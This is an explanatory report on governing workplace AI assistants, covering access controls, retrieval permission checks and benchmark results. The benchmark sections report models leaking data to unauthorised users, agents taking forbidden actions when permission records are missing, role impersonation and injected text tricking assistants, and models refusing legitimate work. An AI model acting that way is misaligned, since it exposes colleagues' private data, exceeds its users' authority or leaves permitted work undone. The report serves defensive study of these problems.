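| Control | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Site blocking | The address of the service | What the user wants to do there |
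| Company login | Who is using a company account | Use of any other account |
| Account check | Which organisation the account belongs to | Whether that account may receive this data |
| Prompt inspection | Text that resembles a known pattern or document | Sensitive facts in ordinary words |
| Warning | Whether the user went ahead | Whether the user was right to |
| Upload block | An attempt to send a file | Anything sensitive in the typed prompt |

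Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network controls also can't show which program on a laptop opened a connection, and that they miss laptops off the network and models that run on the laptop itself. Anthropic's account check likewise has no effect on networks the firm doesn't manage.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts, of which 1 percent contain something sensitive. If the firm's detector catches 90 percent of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will flag 90 sensitive prompts and 495 harmless ones.

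There are 100 sensitive prompts, and the detector catches 90 of them. There are also 9,900 harmless prompts, and it flags 495 of those. It raises 585 alerts in all, and the chance that any one of them is right is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%.$$

If the firm blocks every flagged prompt, it refuses 5.5 harmless prompts for each sensitive one. A bank in the middle of a takeover might accept that, but a marketing department probably wouldn't.

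Warnings disrupt less legitimate work than blocking does, but they prevent fewer exposures. Suppose 60 percent of users who get a correct warning heed it, and everyone who gets a false one carries on. Warnings then prevent 54 exposures and blocking prevents 90. To prevent the extra 36, the firm refuses legitimate work 495 times, or nearly 14 times per exposure. The 60 percent is invented, and it would probably fall over time, because staff who have clicked through five or six false warnings in a row are likely to click through a correct one too.

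Reducing false alarms increases the share of correct alerts much more than catching the last few sensitive prompts does. Catching every sensitive prompt would raise that share only from 15 to 17 percent, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

The same software also performs very differently across teams. If 20 percent of the legal department's prompts are sensitive, 82 percent of the alerts there are correct. It would be reasonable to block flagged prompts in that department and only warn users in the others.

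The ten sensitive prompts that the detector misses raise no alert, so the firm doesn't know about them. They are among 9,415 unflagged prompts, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about one.

Real firms seem to see fewer alerts than this. In its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, Netskope counted an average of 223 policy violations per organisation per month, while a typical organisation sent about 18,000 prompts. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, that many prompts would produce nearly 900 false alerts. Firms may tune their detectors to flag less, which usually means missing more violations, or discard many alerts before anyone counts them. Half the organisations also had no data rules for AI apps that software could enforce. Netskope considers its figure an underestimate.

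Detectors for unapproved agents can also raise false alarms, because ordinary software often behaves like an agent. Canale and Soulis tested two rules based only on behaviour, such as whether a program stays connected to a remote service while it runs commands. Both rules flagged every harmless program that the researchers had built to mimic an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service the program connects to, flagged none of them. They ran this test on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, so it can't show how often the detector would err in a real firm. The detector shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it, but it never blocks anything.

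### Secrets that nobody has marked

The calculation assumes that each prompt is either sensitive or not. Firms often can't tell which, and the prompt's text alone may not be enough to decide.

Source code is fairly easy to recognise, but a function from the firm's trading system may look much like one from a public tutorial. The sensitive part of client data may be the client's identity. "They need to sell by March" is harmless until someone works out who "they" are. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, so a list of oven temperatures could be a bread recipe or a ceramics firm's most valuable asset.

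What counts as inside information, meaning unpublished facts that would move a company's share price, also changes with time. Quarterly results stop being inside information once the company publishes them. A routine memo about a supplier may become sensitive months later, when the firm starts talks to buy that supplier, and someone would then have to go back and mark it.

Netskope's figures on violations need care for the same reason. Source code made up 42 percent of violations, regulated data such as health and financial records 32 percent, and intellectual property 16 percent. Code and card numbers have distinctive forms, which makes them easier to detect than a product plan written in ordinary prose. The ranking may therefore reflect what detectors can recognise as much as what staff send.

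Missing labels weaken any rule that relies on them, including rules about what an assistant may fetch from company files. If a firm forbids staff to enter documents marked "Confidential" into a public assistant, an employee who takes the rule literally may enter an unmarked trade secret. Treating everything unmarked as confidential would be safer, but like the test in Britain's AI Playbook, it would rule out most of the drafts people want help with.

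JPMorgan largely avoids the problem by giving almost everyone an assistant that may receive ordinary working material. Waldron cared about prompts because "so much information is embedded" in them, and a bank can't expect staff to sort every sentence before they type it. Cost also affects who gets access. Many AI products charge for each user, so managers ask whether each person needs a licence, but JPMorgan built its own portal and pays only for the computing that staff use. A firm that buys licences for only one employee in five still has to rely on labels, blocks and warnings for the rest.

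## When does access depend on who the user is?

Employers usually give some staff more access to AI assistants than others for one of four reasons. A user may get more access because they hold a security clearance, need a particular tool for the job, or have completed training. A user may get less access because mistakes in their position do unusual damage.

### A rule for each reason

The Digital Transformation Agency's October 2025 advice to Australian agencies includes role and security clearance among the factors for deciding access to public assistants. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. The advice doesn't explain whether a clearance should increase or reduce access. Public assistants may receive nothing more sensitive than OFFICIAL information, which Australian staff can read without a clearance, so having one doesn't expand what a person may enter. An agency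 could give cleared staff less access, since they handle secrets that they might paste in by mistake. Clearance makes more sense as a condition for using an approved assistant that can fetch classified files.

Britain's Department for Education (2026) sorts staff by job need. In a written answer of 10 June 2026, it told Parliament that most staff should use Microsoft Copilot Chat, while "a limited number of technical staff" may also use Claude. Rank makes no difference. Ministers, their political advisers and officials may all use only approved tools, and nobody may put departmental information into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. (The answer also names the AI Playbook as still governing the use of AI, which adds to the doubt about its status.)

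Under the interim policy announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), anyone, including judges, must complete an initial training course before using generative AI for court work. The policy doesn't mention a test, so completing the course doesn't show that a judge can spot an invented citation.

Kerala, a state in southern India, restricts how judges use AI because they have the power to send people to prison. The High Court's policy of July 2025 lets district judges use approved assistants for research, translation and summaries of case records, but they may never use AI to arrive at a finding, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. This limit is hard to maintain because even a permitted summary can influence the finding if it leaves out the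 defendant's alibi.

### Interns, lawyers and lawmakers

NDTV's *Kerala High Court bans AI tools for decision making* reports that Kerala's policy also covers interns and law clerks, and applies to judicial work on personal, court-owned and third-party devices. New York's policy covers everything staff do on court-owned devices and all court work on other devices. Both policies therefore apply to private phones, where the courts can see very little of what happens. Kerala threatens disciplinary action for violations.

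Under the New York State Unified Court System's AI policy, any judge or supervisor may forbid a subordinate to use an approved product for a particular task. The courts approve products as technically safe, but an approved product may still be unsuitable for some tasks. For example, a judge could let an experienced clerk summarise a transcript with Copilot but tell an intern to read the whole transcript. The policy doesn't let supervisors permit products that the courts haven't approved.

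Lawyers who appear in the same courts have much more freedom. Since 1 June 2026, a rule from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) has allowed them to prepare court papers with AI without disclosing it, as long as they review the result carefully. A lawyer can draft a motion with an assistant, but once it is filed, a court clerk may not upload it to ChatGPT, even if it is a public record. The courts prohibit this because a judge might later seal the case, or someone might have failed to black out private details. The difference makes some sense, since lawyers answer to their own clients for keeping those clients' secrets, while a clerk handles confidential information from everyone who files.

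Legislatures face a different problem, because their members are not employees whom an IT department can easily discipline. The US Senate has given all its users much the same choice. In March 2026 its administrators approved three assistants for use with Senate data, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. Officials told the Senate Appropriations Committee that every user could use Copilot Chat for free and also have a licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

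The House allows Claude as well, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which described Congress as adopting AI "with little oversight". Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that she preferred Grok, which isn't on the newspaper's list of cleared assistants. Her remark suggests that not everyone pays attention to the list, though it doesn't show that anyone gave Grok official data.

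The European Parliament applied the same restriction to lawmakers and staff in February 2026, when it switched off the built-in AI features on their work devices, as The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports. Parliament's technical staff could not guarantee where the data would end up, because functions such as email summaries can send text to outside servers. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary.

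### Exceptions for senior people

Some organisations let their leaders use tools that other staff may not. The acting head of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had such an exception for ChatGPT.

There is a reasonable case for making exceptions for senior leaders. A minister may deal with several unrelated subjects in a morning, and an assistant limited to one team's files would be nearly useless to them. Somebody also has to try a new assistant before the organisation approves it, and leaders who have never used one are badly placed to decide what their staff may do with it.

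Leaders don't need to put sensitive data into a public assistant, whether to test it or to carry out wide duties. They can test it with published or invented documents, and a minister's wide duties are a reason to provide an approved assistant with wider access. A leader who is allowed to use a tool outside the approved list can still be held to the same limits on data.

Senior people also hold the material that would do the most damage, such as takeover plans and cabinet papers. Their prompts range over many subjects, so a few weeks of prompts could amount to the kind of compilation that worries the military. Checks on senior people are also weaker in practice. For example, a junior analyst who sees an alert about the chief executive has to decide whether to report the person who runs the company.

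The Kerala High Court's policy binds the district courts but not the High Court itself, which may in effect create an exception for senior judges. Jhalnia (2025), in *Bench and Bot*, objects that an error by a High Court judge who relies on a chatbot would do far more damage than one by a district judge, and that litigants may wonder why only the lower court faces restrictions. The High Court may have addressed only the district courts because it supervises them, and leaving its own judges out of the policy doesn't give them permission. It could still have bound itself, as New York's courts did.

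There is some evidence that leaders are more willing than their staff to take risks. In a survey published in January by BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to prevent data theft, 69 percent of presidents and top executives believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37 percent of administrative staff. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees for BlackFog in November 2025, half in Britain and half in the United States, all at organisations with more than 500 staff.

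BlackFog's announcement doesn't give the number of top executives among the 2,000 respondents. Even if there were only 100, the usual margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so the 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger weakness is that the survey measured an opinion, and an executive who puts speed first in principle may still follow the rules. Weighing speed against risk is also part of an executive's job.

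The same finding then appeared under a second company's name. In June, Teramind's *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026) reported that 69 percent of top executives put speed ahead of security, against 37 percent of frontline employees. Teramind, which sells software for monitoring staff, had surveyed 300 security chiefs, who can't have supplied a figure for frontline employees. Teramind's full study, *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026), draws partly on other organisations' research and repeats several of BlackFog's numbers, including 66 percent for directors and senior vice presidents. All of these figures almost certainly came from BlackFog's survey.

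By the end of the month, Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) was citing BlackFog as a separate survey with "a similar pattern". It also described leaders as the most likely to bypass AI policy, which neither company's 69 percent figure can show. Both figures probably come from one survey by a company with something to sell, and that survey provides no evidence of how leaders behave when they have an exception.

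### When the provider chooses the users

An AI provider can also base access on who the user is, for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

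Fable's safeguards often pass a flagged question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This protects against misuse, but it also hinders people whose job is to find weaknesses before criminals do.

Those people can apply for one of the three levels of access set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A *red team* attacks systems, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses.

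| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests | Testing power grids or interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main check | Identity and a description of the work | Evidence of skill and genuine security work | In-depth review with the US government |
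| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

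Other conditions rely on the applicant's honesty. A firm that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices, but one that lies about the checks could presumably still pass. The lowest level is also more open than the launch suggested. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes Mythos as limited to authorised organisations, but according to the help page, a verified individual with a paid plan can get it through Defense Access.

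The employer then decides which of its staff get the approved access. Anthropic recommends Red Team Access for testers, Defense Access for other security staff and developers, and neither for everyone else. An Enterprise customer can follow this advice by assigning access to roles. On the Team plan, access applies to every user, so a receptionist gets the same cyber capabilities as a security engineer.

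Providers can also limit what users can do with a model instead of who can use it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their own code for flaws and suggests repairs. This gives them much narrower access than an open-ended conversation with the model would.

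All the tiers in earlier sections protect data from the wrong system or reader, whereas Anthropic's tiers protect other people from the user. These aims can conflict. The verification programme requires data retention unless the customer has an exemption, but a red team's findings include its employer's unrepaired weaknesses, which a firm would be very reluctant to have stored elsewhere. Even if a user passes the provider's checks, the employer's own rules may not allow that data to leave.

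Government and Anthropic checks can also favour different people. A security clearance gives an intelligence officer access to more government files, but working for an intelligence agency's contractor could count against an application for access under Anthropic's tiers. In October, Anthropic explained that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

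### Two roles in one day

A clearance or a training certificate stays the same all day, but job need and the risk of a position depend on the task, so they can change from one hour to the next.

Suppose a part-time judge under New York's policy also practises law. In the morning, the judge drafts a client's motion on a private laptop with a paid ChatGPT subscription. The rule for lawyers allows this, subject to careful review and the duty to keep the client's secrets. In the afternoon, the judge uses the same laptop to read motions in another case. This is court work, so it falls under the courts' policy, which prohibits paid ChatGPT subscriptions. The judge may use the free version, but may not upload the motions to it or let any assistant decide them. The judge is as competent and trustworthy as in the morning, and neither the laptop nor ChatGPT can detect the change of role.

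Software can help if the user has to choose a role explicitly. For example, an engineer at a security firm might test the firm's own servers in the morning and a client's in the afternoon. Anthropic's default access covers only the internal work, and the firm needs separate approval to serve clients. On Anthropic's developer platform, the firm can keep each kind of work in its own workspace, which it can't do on the Team plan. The engineer can still pick the wrong workspace, but an auditor can check the separation.

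Giving a person both roles' permissions at once is worse. Suppose the payroll officer at the invented firm covers for the sales manager one afternoon. If both roles are active and the officer asks the assistant to write to a customer, it may search the payroll files for background. Bell's idea of a *current* level suggests activating one role at a time and letting the assistant fetch only that role's files. The firm would have to separate saved chats and memory too, because the morning's conversation about salaries would otherwise still be available after the officer switched roles. Staff will find the switching tedious, and an administrator who gets enough complaints may leave both roles on.

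## Can an approved assistant keep data from colleagues who may not see it?

An approved assistant can reliably keep a file from a colleague if ordinary software checks that person's permissions before the language model receives the file. If the model has to enforce the rules itself, it will sometimes break them. The software check still relies on permissions that somebody set by hand, which may be outdated or wrong.

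The invented firm barred its sales manager from using assistant B because B might answer from the payroll files. With a permission check, the firm could let everyone use B and still protect those files.

### The check during retrieval

Most business systems store an *access control list* with each file, a list of the people and groups allowed to open it. An assistant can use the same lists. If the sales manager asks what the firm spent on trade fairs last year, the assistant can limit its answer to information from files the manager is allowed to open.

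1. Before anyone asks anything, the assistant's software splits the firm's files into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It turns the manager's question into numbers in the same way.
3. It discards every passage from a file that the manager may not open.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by how closely they match the question, and adds the best few to the prompt.
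5. The model writes an answer from those passages.

Because of step 3, the model never receives the payroll files, so no wording of the question can make it quote them. This is Bell and LaPadula's reading rule, applied to the person who asks. Checking only the finished answer is much weaker, because software that searches it for salary figures will miss "the lawyer earns slightly more than you do".

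The check can still use an outdated access list. If the software copies the lists once a night and the firm takes an employee off a project in the morning, the assistant will treat that employee as a member until the next copy. Looking up the current list for every question avoids this but makes the assistant slower. Old chats are harder to deal with, since an answer the employee was allowed to see last month may still be in the chat history.

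### Files shared too widely

Permissions record who can open a file, but not everyone who can open it should. Suppose the payroll officer once needed help with a spreadsheet of salaries, couldn't work out how to share it with one colleague, and shared it with the whole firm. Nobody noticed for four years, because nobody else knew the file existed. Then the sales manager asks B what to offer a new recruit. The spreadsheet is the best match among the firm's files and the manager has permission to open it, so B quotes it.

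The check worked as intended. Until then, the file had been safe only because it was hard to find. The manager came across colleagues' salaries without looking for them or needing to know the file's name or location.

If a firm has 200,000 files and has shared one in 400 too widely, it has 500 overshared files. An employee browsing folders by hand might come across a few of them in a year, but the assistant searches all 500 every time anyone asks a question.

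Real products have exposed data to employees who were not meant to see it. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, cites a 2024 news report that customers of the company's Copilot had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. The paper proposes strict permission checks, but mentions only briefly, at the end, that the permissions themselves can be wrong.

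Before switching an assistant on, a firm can find many of the files that are shared too widely by listing everything all staff can open and asking the owners whether they intended that. It can also keep HR and finance folders out of the search until someone has reviewed them, which protects the folders immediately but makes the assistant less useful to HR and finance staff. A simple test is to log in as a junior employee and ask the assistant what the chief executive earns.

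### Do answers inherit labels?

A *sensitivity label* is a tag stored with a file, such as "Internal" or "Restricted", that software can read. An access list names the people who may open the file, whereas a label describes what is in it. Software can apply rules based on the label, such as encrypting the file or blocking attempts to email it outside the firm.

Labels can protect some files that people have shared too widely. If the firm forbids B to use Restricted files for anyone outside payroll, the salary spreadsheet stays out of the manager's answer even though its access list is wrong. This works only if someone labelled the spreadsheet, and a person who carelessly shared it with everyone may not have labelled it either.

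An answer is new text, so it has no label until the software gives it one. The usual rule for mixed material is to apply the highest label, which is easy here because the software records which files it fetched. But the model may not have used all of them. Suppose B fetches five Internal passages and one Restricted passage, and the answer draws only on the Internal ones. Labelling the answer Restricted is safe but stricter than necessary. If this happens often enough, much of the firm's routine writing will end up Restricted, and staff will start habitually lowering labels without checking the text. Asking the model which passages it used would reduce this over-labelling, but the model could be wrong.

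The label also has to stay with the answer when the user saves or copies it. An answer saved as a document may keep its label, but two sentences copied into a chat program will probably lose it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software might recognise the copied sentences, but it can easily miss a paraphrase. Commercial assistants have also failed to follow the labels on original files. Before relying on labels, a firm should use a harmless file marked Restricted to test whether the assistant follows the label and whether saved and copied answers keep it.

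### When several people will read the answer

Checking the person who asks isn't enough if other people will see the answer. If the payroll officer asks B about salaries in a group chat, B might fetch the pay file for the officer and show the figures to everyone in the chat.

The Microsoft researchers' rule in *Position* is that the assistant may use a document only if every participant may open it. If $A(d)$ is the set of people on document $d$'s access list and $P$ is the set of participants, the assistant may use $d$ only if

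$$P \subseteq A(d).$$

The participants include anyone who will receive the result, such as people copied on an email or everyone with access to a shared document.

Suppose the invented firm has these three documents, and its lawyer joins the two familiar users.

| May open | Payroll officer | Sales manager | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer contract | No | Yes | Yes |
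| Pay file | Yes | No | No |

In a chat between the sales manager and the lawyer, B can use the travel policy and the contract. If the payroll officer joins, B can use only the travel policy. Adding a person to a chat can remove documents but never add any, so an assistant in a chat with the whole firm can use only what everyone there may read.

The rule is stricter for a model that the firm has *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on its own documents. Such a model may repeat or paraphrase what it learned, and there is no separate passage to discard when the user lacks access. The researchers therefore let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document in its training data.

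| Model tuned on | Who may use it | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel policy | All three | 3 |
| Travel policy and contract | Sales manager, lawyer | 4 |
| Travel policy and pay file | Payroll officer | 2 |
| All three documents | Nobody | 0 |

Nobody may use a model trained on every document. The researchers suggest looking for the combination of documents and users where the number of documents multiplied by the number of users is largest, which here is the model for the sales manager and the lawyer. No fast method is known for finding the best combination among millions of files, so they use a shortcut. They take each distinct access list as a possible group of users, collect every document that the whole group may open, and then add anyone else who may open all of those documents. Microsoft sells a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning.

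The researchers considered gentler protections for tuned models and rejected them. One was *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. It can hide one employee's salary, but a confidential pay policy may appear in hundreds of documents, and hiding it would take so much noise that the model would be useless.

Tuned models also make it harder to change who can see what. If the lawyer loses access to the contract, the retrieval check can exclude it as soon as the lawyer asks another question. The tuned model still contains the contract, so the firm has to withdraw the lawyer's access to the whole model.

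Applied literally, the rule would make an email assistant nearly useless for writing to customers, because customers can open almost none of the firm's files. The researchers make an exception if the user reviews each draft, in which case the assistant may ask the user for consent to include a file that the recipient can't open. If the assistant sends emails by itself, it must leave the file out. The exception assumes that the user is entitled to give consent, but an employee may be allowed to read a file but not to share it. The firm would need to record permission to share separately.

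Text in an email or document can also manipulate an assistant into revealing what it has read, which is another reason to keep a file out of the prompt unless every recipient is allowed to see it.

### When the model has to enforce the rules

Fixed checks usually work on whole files, which can mix sensitive and harmless material. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of an HR document that contains both office addresses and performance reports. Blocking the document keeps staff from seeing the addresses, but letting it through may show them the reports. The researchers would like models to follow access rules as they write, in addition to the usual checks.

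To test how well models keep data from colleagues who may not see it, researchers invented a company with 45,233 employees and put three sets of 3,500 questions to seven models. Each prompt contained the record the user wanted, five other employees' records, and the access rules. Only an employee, their supervisor, and HR could see that employee's data.

Grok-2 did best, handling 80.5 percent of requests correctly on average, with 95.5 percent for legitimate requests and 65.5 percent for unauthorised ones. It rarely garbled an answer, so it must have leaked the data in roughly a third of the unauthorised cases. Llama 3.3 handled 97.5 percent of legitimate requests correctly but only 24.1 percent of unauthorised ones, mostly because it gave the data to almost anyone. GPT-4o gave supervisors, who were entitled to an answer, the right one only 59.3 percent of the time. No model was right in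 more than 51 percent of cases when users lied about who they were in text formatted like the system's own instructions.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in separate filters that check the question before retrieval and the answer afterwards. Companies don't publish their confidential files, so the researchers tested the filters on 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons and treated character classes as job roles. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not about healing spells. With the best of four small models, the filters got 85 percent of 389 queries right.

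That figure combines two kinds of error. Of the 389 queries, 261 were forbidden, and the filters caught 91 percent of these, which leaves about 24 leaks. The reported precision of 0.87 implies that the filters also refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate queries, or 28 percent. The table scales these results to 10,000 queries. The researchers compared the filters with exact matching, a fixed check of the user's role against the roles listed for each spell.

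| Method | Share of queries that are forbidden | Leaks | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model filters | 67%, as in the test | About 600 | About 910 |
| Exact matching | 67%, as in the test | About 130 | About 810 |
| Model filters | 1% | About 9 | About 2,750 |

The last row is closer to an ordinary office, where most people ask about their own work. The assistant rarely leaks data because few people ask for anything forbidden. But it turns away more than a quarter of legitimate questions, which would make it very annoying to use.

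Exact matching leaked less than a quarter as often as the model filters. The researchers attribute its remaining errors to the search, which sometimes missed the right spell, and to the answering model, which sometimes used what it had learned about the game in training. A firm's secrets shouldn't be in a public model's training data, so exact matching would probably leak even less often when used to protect them.

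Training a model on the access rules helps, but it does not reliably keep data from unauthorised colleagues. Almheiri and colleagues reported accuracy of 90.0 and 89.3 percent for the best system on each of their two datasets, but these systems still granted 18.9 and 25.2 percent of unauthorised requests. They rejected nearly every request from an invented outsider, but only 81 and 75 percent of requests from real company roles that lacked permission. The lower rates matter more for an assistant that only employees can reach, because its unauthorised requests would come from people in real roles.

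Longer rules cause more errors. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave four models questions about databases in which each role could see only certain tables and columns. They compared three designs:

- one model that both applies the rules and writes the database query
- one model that writes the query and another that checks it against the rules
- a model trained on examples of permitted and refused queries.

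The separate checker improved refusals for all four models. Training worked even better on databases like those in the training data, but much worse on a more complex collection. With the checker, the share of queries wrongly permitted rose from 5.5 percent under short policies (about 2,700 characters) to 33 percent under long ones (about 22,700).

The 33 percent figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that this system caught 97 percent of the queries it should have refused under long policies, and both can't be true as the paper defines them. The two figures would be consistent if the 97 percent described permitted queries or the 33 percent described wrongful refusals. In either case, one kind of error became six times as common, and large organisations tend to have long policies.

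The lowest leakage comes from a method that changes the model's internal calculations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its internal state in a small number of consistent directions. In one model, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80 percent of the variation. They then adjusted the state along such directions:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\big).$$

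Here $h$ is the model's internal state at one layer, $R$ picks out the directions related to permissions, $\psi_k$ is a correction learned for permission level $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's strength. If $\alpha$ is too high, the model also withholds permitted information.

The test used hospital documents with four roles and four permission levels. With no rules, two small models leaked restricted information in about 97 percent of cases. With the rules written in the prompt, they leaked in 9.0 and 42.2 percent. The best version of the new method reduced this to 0.0 and 2.5 percent. Accuracy stayed about the same for one model and improved greatly for the other. When users pretended to be administrators, the first model leaked in 1.0 percent of cases.

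A system that leaks nothing in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true leak rate as high as about 0.3 percent, or 30 leaks in 10,000 similar requests. Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend using their method in addition to ordinary access control.

### Do current models do better?

The models in those tests are small or old. The best current models are much better at refusing forbidden requests, but they still put too much private information into messages they are allowed to write.

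*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave 12 models jobs in simulated company systems, with one security check removed so that a forbidden action would succeed. Most tasks came in pairs that differed in whether the rules allowed the action. In one pair, a supervisor asks the assistant to approve a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in one version and takes effect later in the other.

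GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided the forbidden action in 99.1 percent of runs, Gemini 4 in 98.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 96.3 percent. The worst model, Seed 2.1 Turbo, avoided it in 62.7 percent. Some of the safety interfered with legitimate work, since Astra left 15.8 percent of permitted tasks unfinished. Gemini 4 was almost as safe and left only 5.8 percent unfinished, so a model doesn't have to be that unhelpful to be safe. The scoring software incorrectly scored 18 of 284 deliberately tricky cases, so a one-point difference between two models means little.

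Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, got far worse results when they tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that involved moving information between applications such as email, documents and calendars. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate, leaking something in 32.5 percent of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4 percent, though it avoided 89.5 percent of the forbidden actions in Zhao and Lin's test.

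Zhao and Lin tested whether the assistant would do something that the rules forbid, while Guo and colleagues gave it a permitted task and checked whether it included private details that the recipient didn't need. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and GPT-6 Astra also sends the hiring manager the candidate's background check. The researchers also reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, such as by asking for a more self-contained briefing. Ordinary requests would presumably cause fewer leaks, though many managers do ask for briefings of this kind.

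The agents protected credit card numbers fairly well, leaking them 17.1 percent of the time on average, but leaked personal preferences 84.7 percent of the time. Data loss prevention (DLP) software has a similar weakness. Participant-aware retrieval, which limits what the assistant fetches to what the people in the conversation may see, would help. If the hiring manager may not open the background check, the assistant would never fetch it when writing an email to that manager.

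*MuPPET* (2026) finds that models leak substantially more private information in group conversations than one to one. With 12 colleagues in a chat and five private facts about the user, the assistant has to judge correctly whether each colleague may see each fact, which makes 60 judgments.

Part of the cause may be how developers train models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that training conversations normally have a single user, so software has to combine several people's messages into one user's turn and label who wrote each. They tested 26 models, including in a scenario where the model controlled access to shared data such as a salary database. Privacy violations there increased as the conversation went on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models leaked private information in roughly 40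 percent of summaries of meetings with several people, even with explicit privacy instructions. Giving each user a separate session and memory avoids much of this risk.

### When the assistant can send, edit or delete

An assistant that can take actions can change or destroy a file, or reveal it to people who never asked the assistant for anything. For instance, if it edits a shared document, everyone who can open the document can see the new text.

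Such an assistant needs its own access rights, and the easiest way to provide them is through one powerful account that serves all users. This is dangerous because a junior employee could get the assistant to do things the employee isn't allowed to do. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The assistant should instead act with the rights of the person instructing it, so that the payroll system rejects the sales manager's request whether the manager or the assistant sends it.

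An assistant should have only the user's rights that it needs for the task. A sales manager may be allowed to delete every customer record but knows that doing so would be a disaster. An assistant with the same right could delete them all in a few seconds after misreading an instruction to "clear out the old ones".

| Action | Right the assistant needs | Should a person confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| Find last year's contract | Read that customer's folder | No |
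| Draft the offer | Create a file in the drafts folder | No |
| Correct the shared price list | Edit that one file | Yes, unless the firm can easily restore the old version |
| Email the offer | Send to that customer's address | Yes |
| Delete old drafts | Delete within the drafts folder | Yes, if the deletion is permanent |

Asking for confirmation makes sense before actions that are hard to undo, and an email to a customer is about as hard to undo as a deletion. If the assistant asked about every small step, staff would soon click through the requests as they do with false DLP warnings. The request should show the recipient, the exact text and the files it draws on, because staff can't judge an email from the prompt "Send email?" alone.

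Ordinary software can decide when to ask a person for confirmation. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a stage in Gemini's system for running commands that allows a command, denies it or requires a person to confirm it, depending on the settings. Confirmation shouldn't override the limits on that person's authority. A supervisor with a limit of 50,000 can't legitimately approve a payment of 86,400 by clicking "Yes".

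Leaving the model to decide when to stop is risky if information is missing. In another experiment with six models, Zhao and Lin removed the records that showed whether an action was allowed. The models went ahead in 10.3 percent of runs, compared with 3.5 percent when the records clearly forbade the action. In one task that required a complete running total of data sent across borders, the models went ahead without the total in 26 of 36 runs, and all six did so at least once. Four privacy tasks produced most of the difference, and the difference in the other tasks was small enough to be chance. Ordinary software can avoid this problem by refusing any action for which it can't find a permission.

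Permissions can also get lost when one assistant passes work to another. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant handed a request to a specialist assistant without saying what the user was allowed to see. The specialist could ask, but did so in only six of 90 runs, and never used the reply to enforce the user's limits. The result suggests that every request should include the user's identity and limits, and that the tool holding the data should check them. It doesn't show how often this happens in real firms, because the researchers deliberately weakened the set-up, for example by encouraging the specialist to trust the first assistant and by removing the permission check from the tool that held the data.

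### What a firm can guarantee

A fixed check gives the same result every time for the same user, file and permissions. If those are correct and the software works, a firm can guarantee that:

- a file the user may not open never enters the prompt
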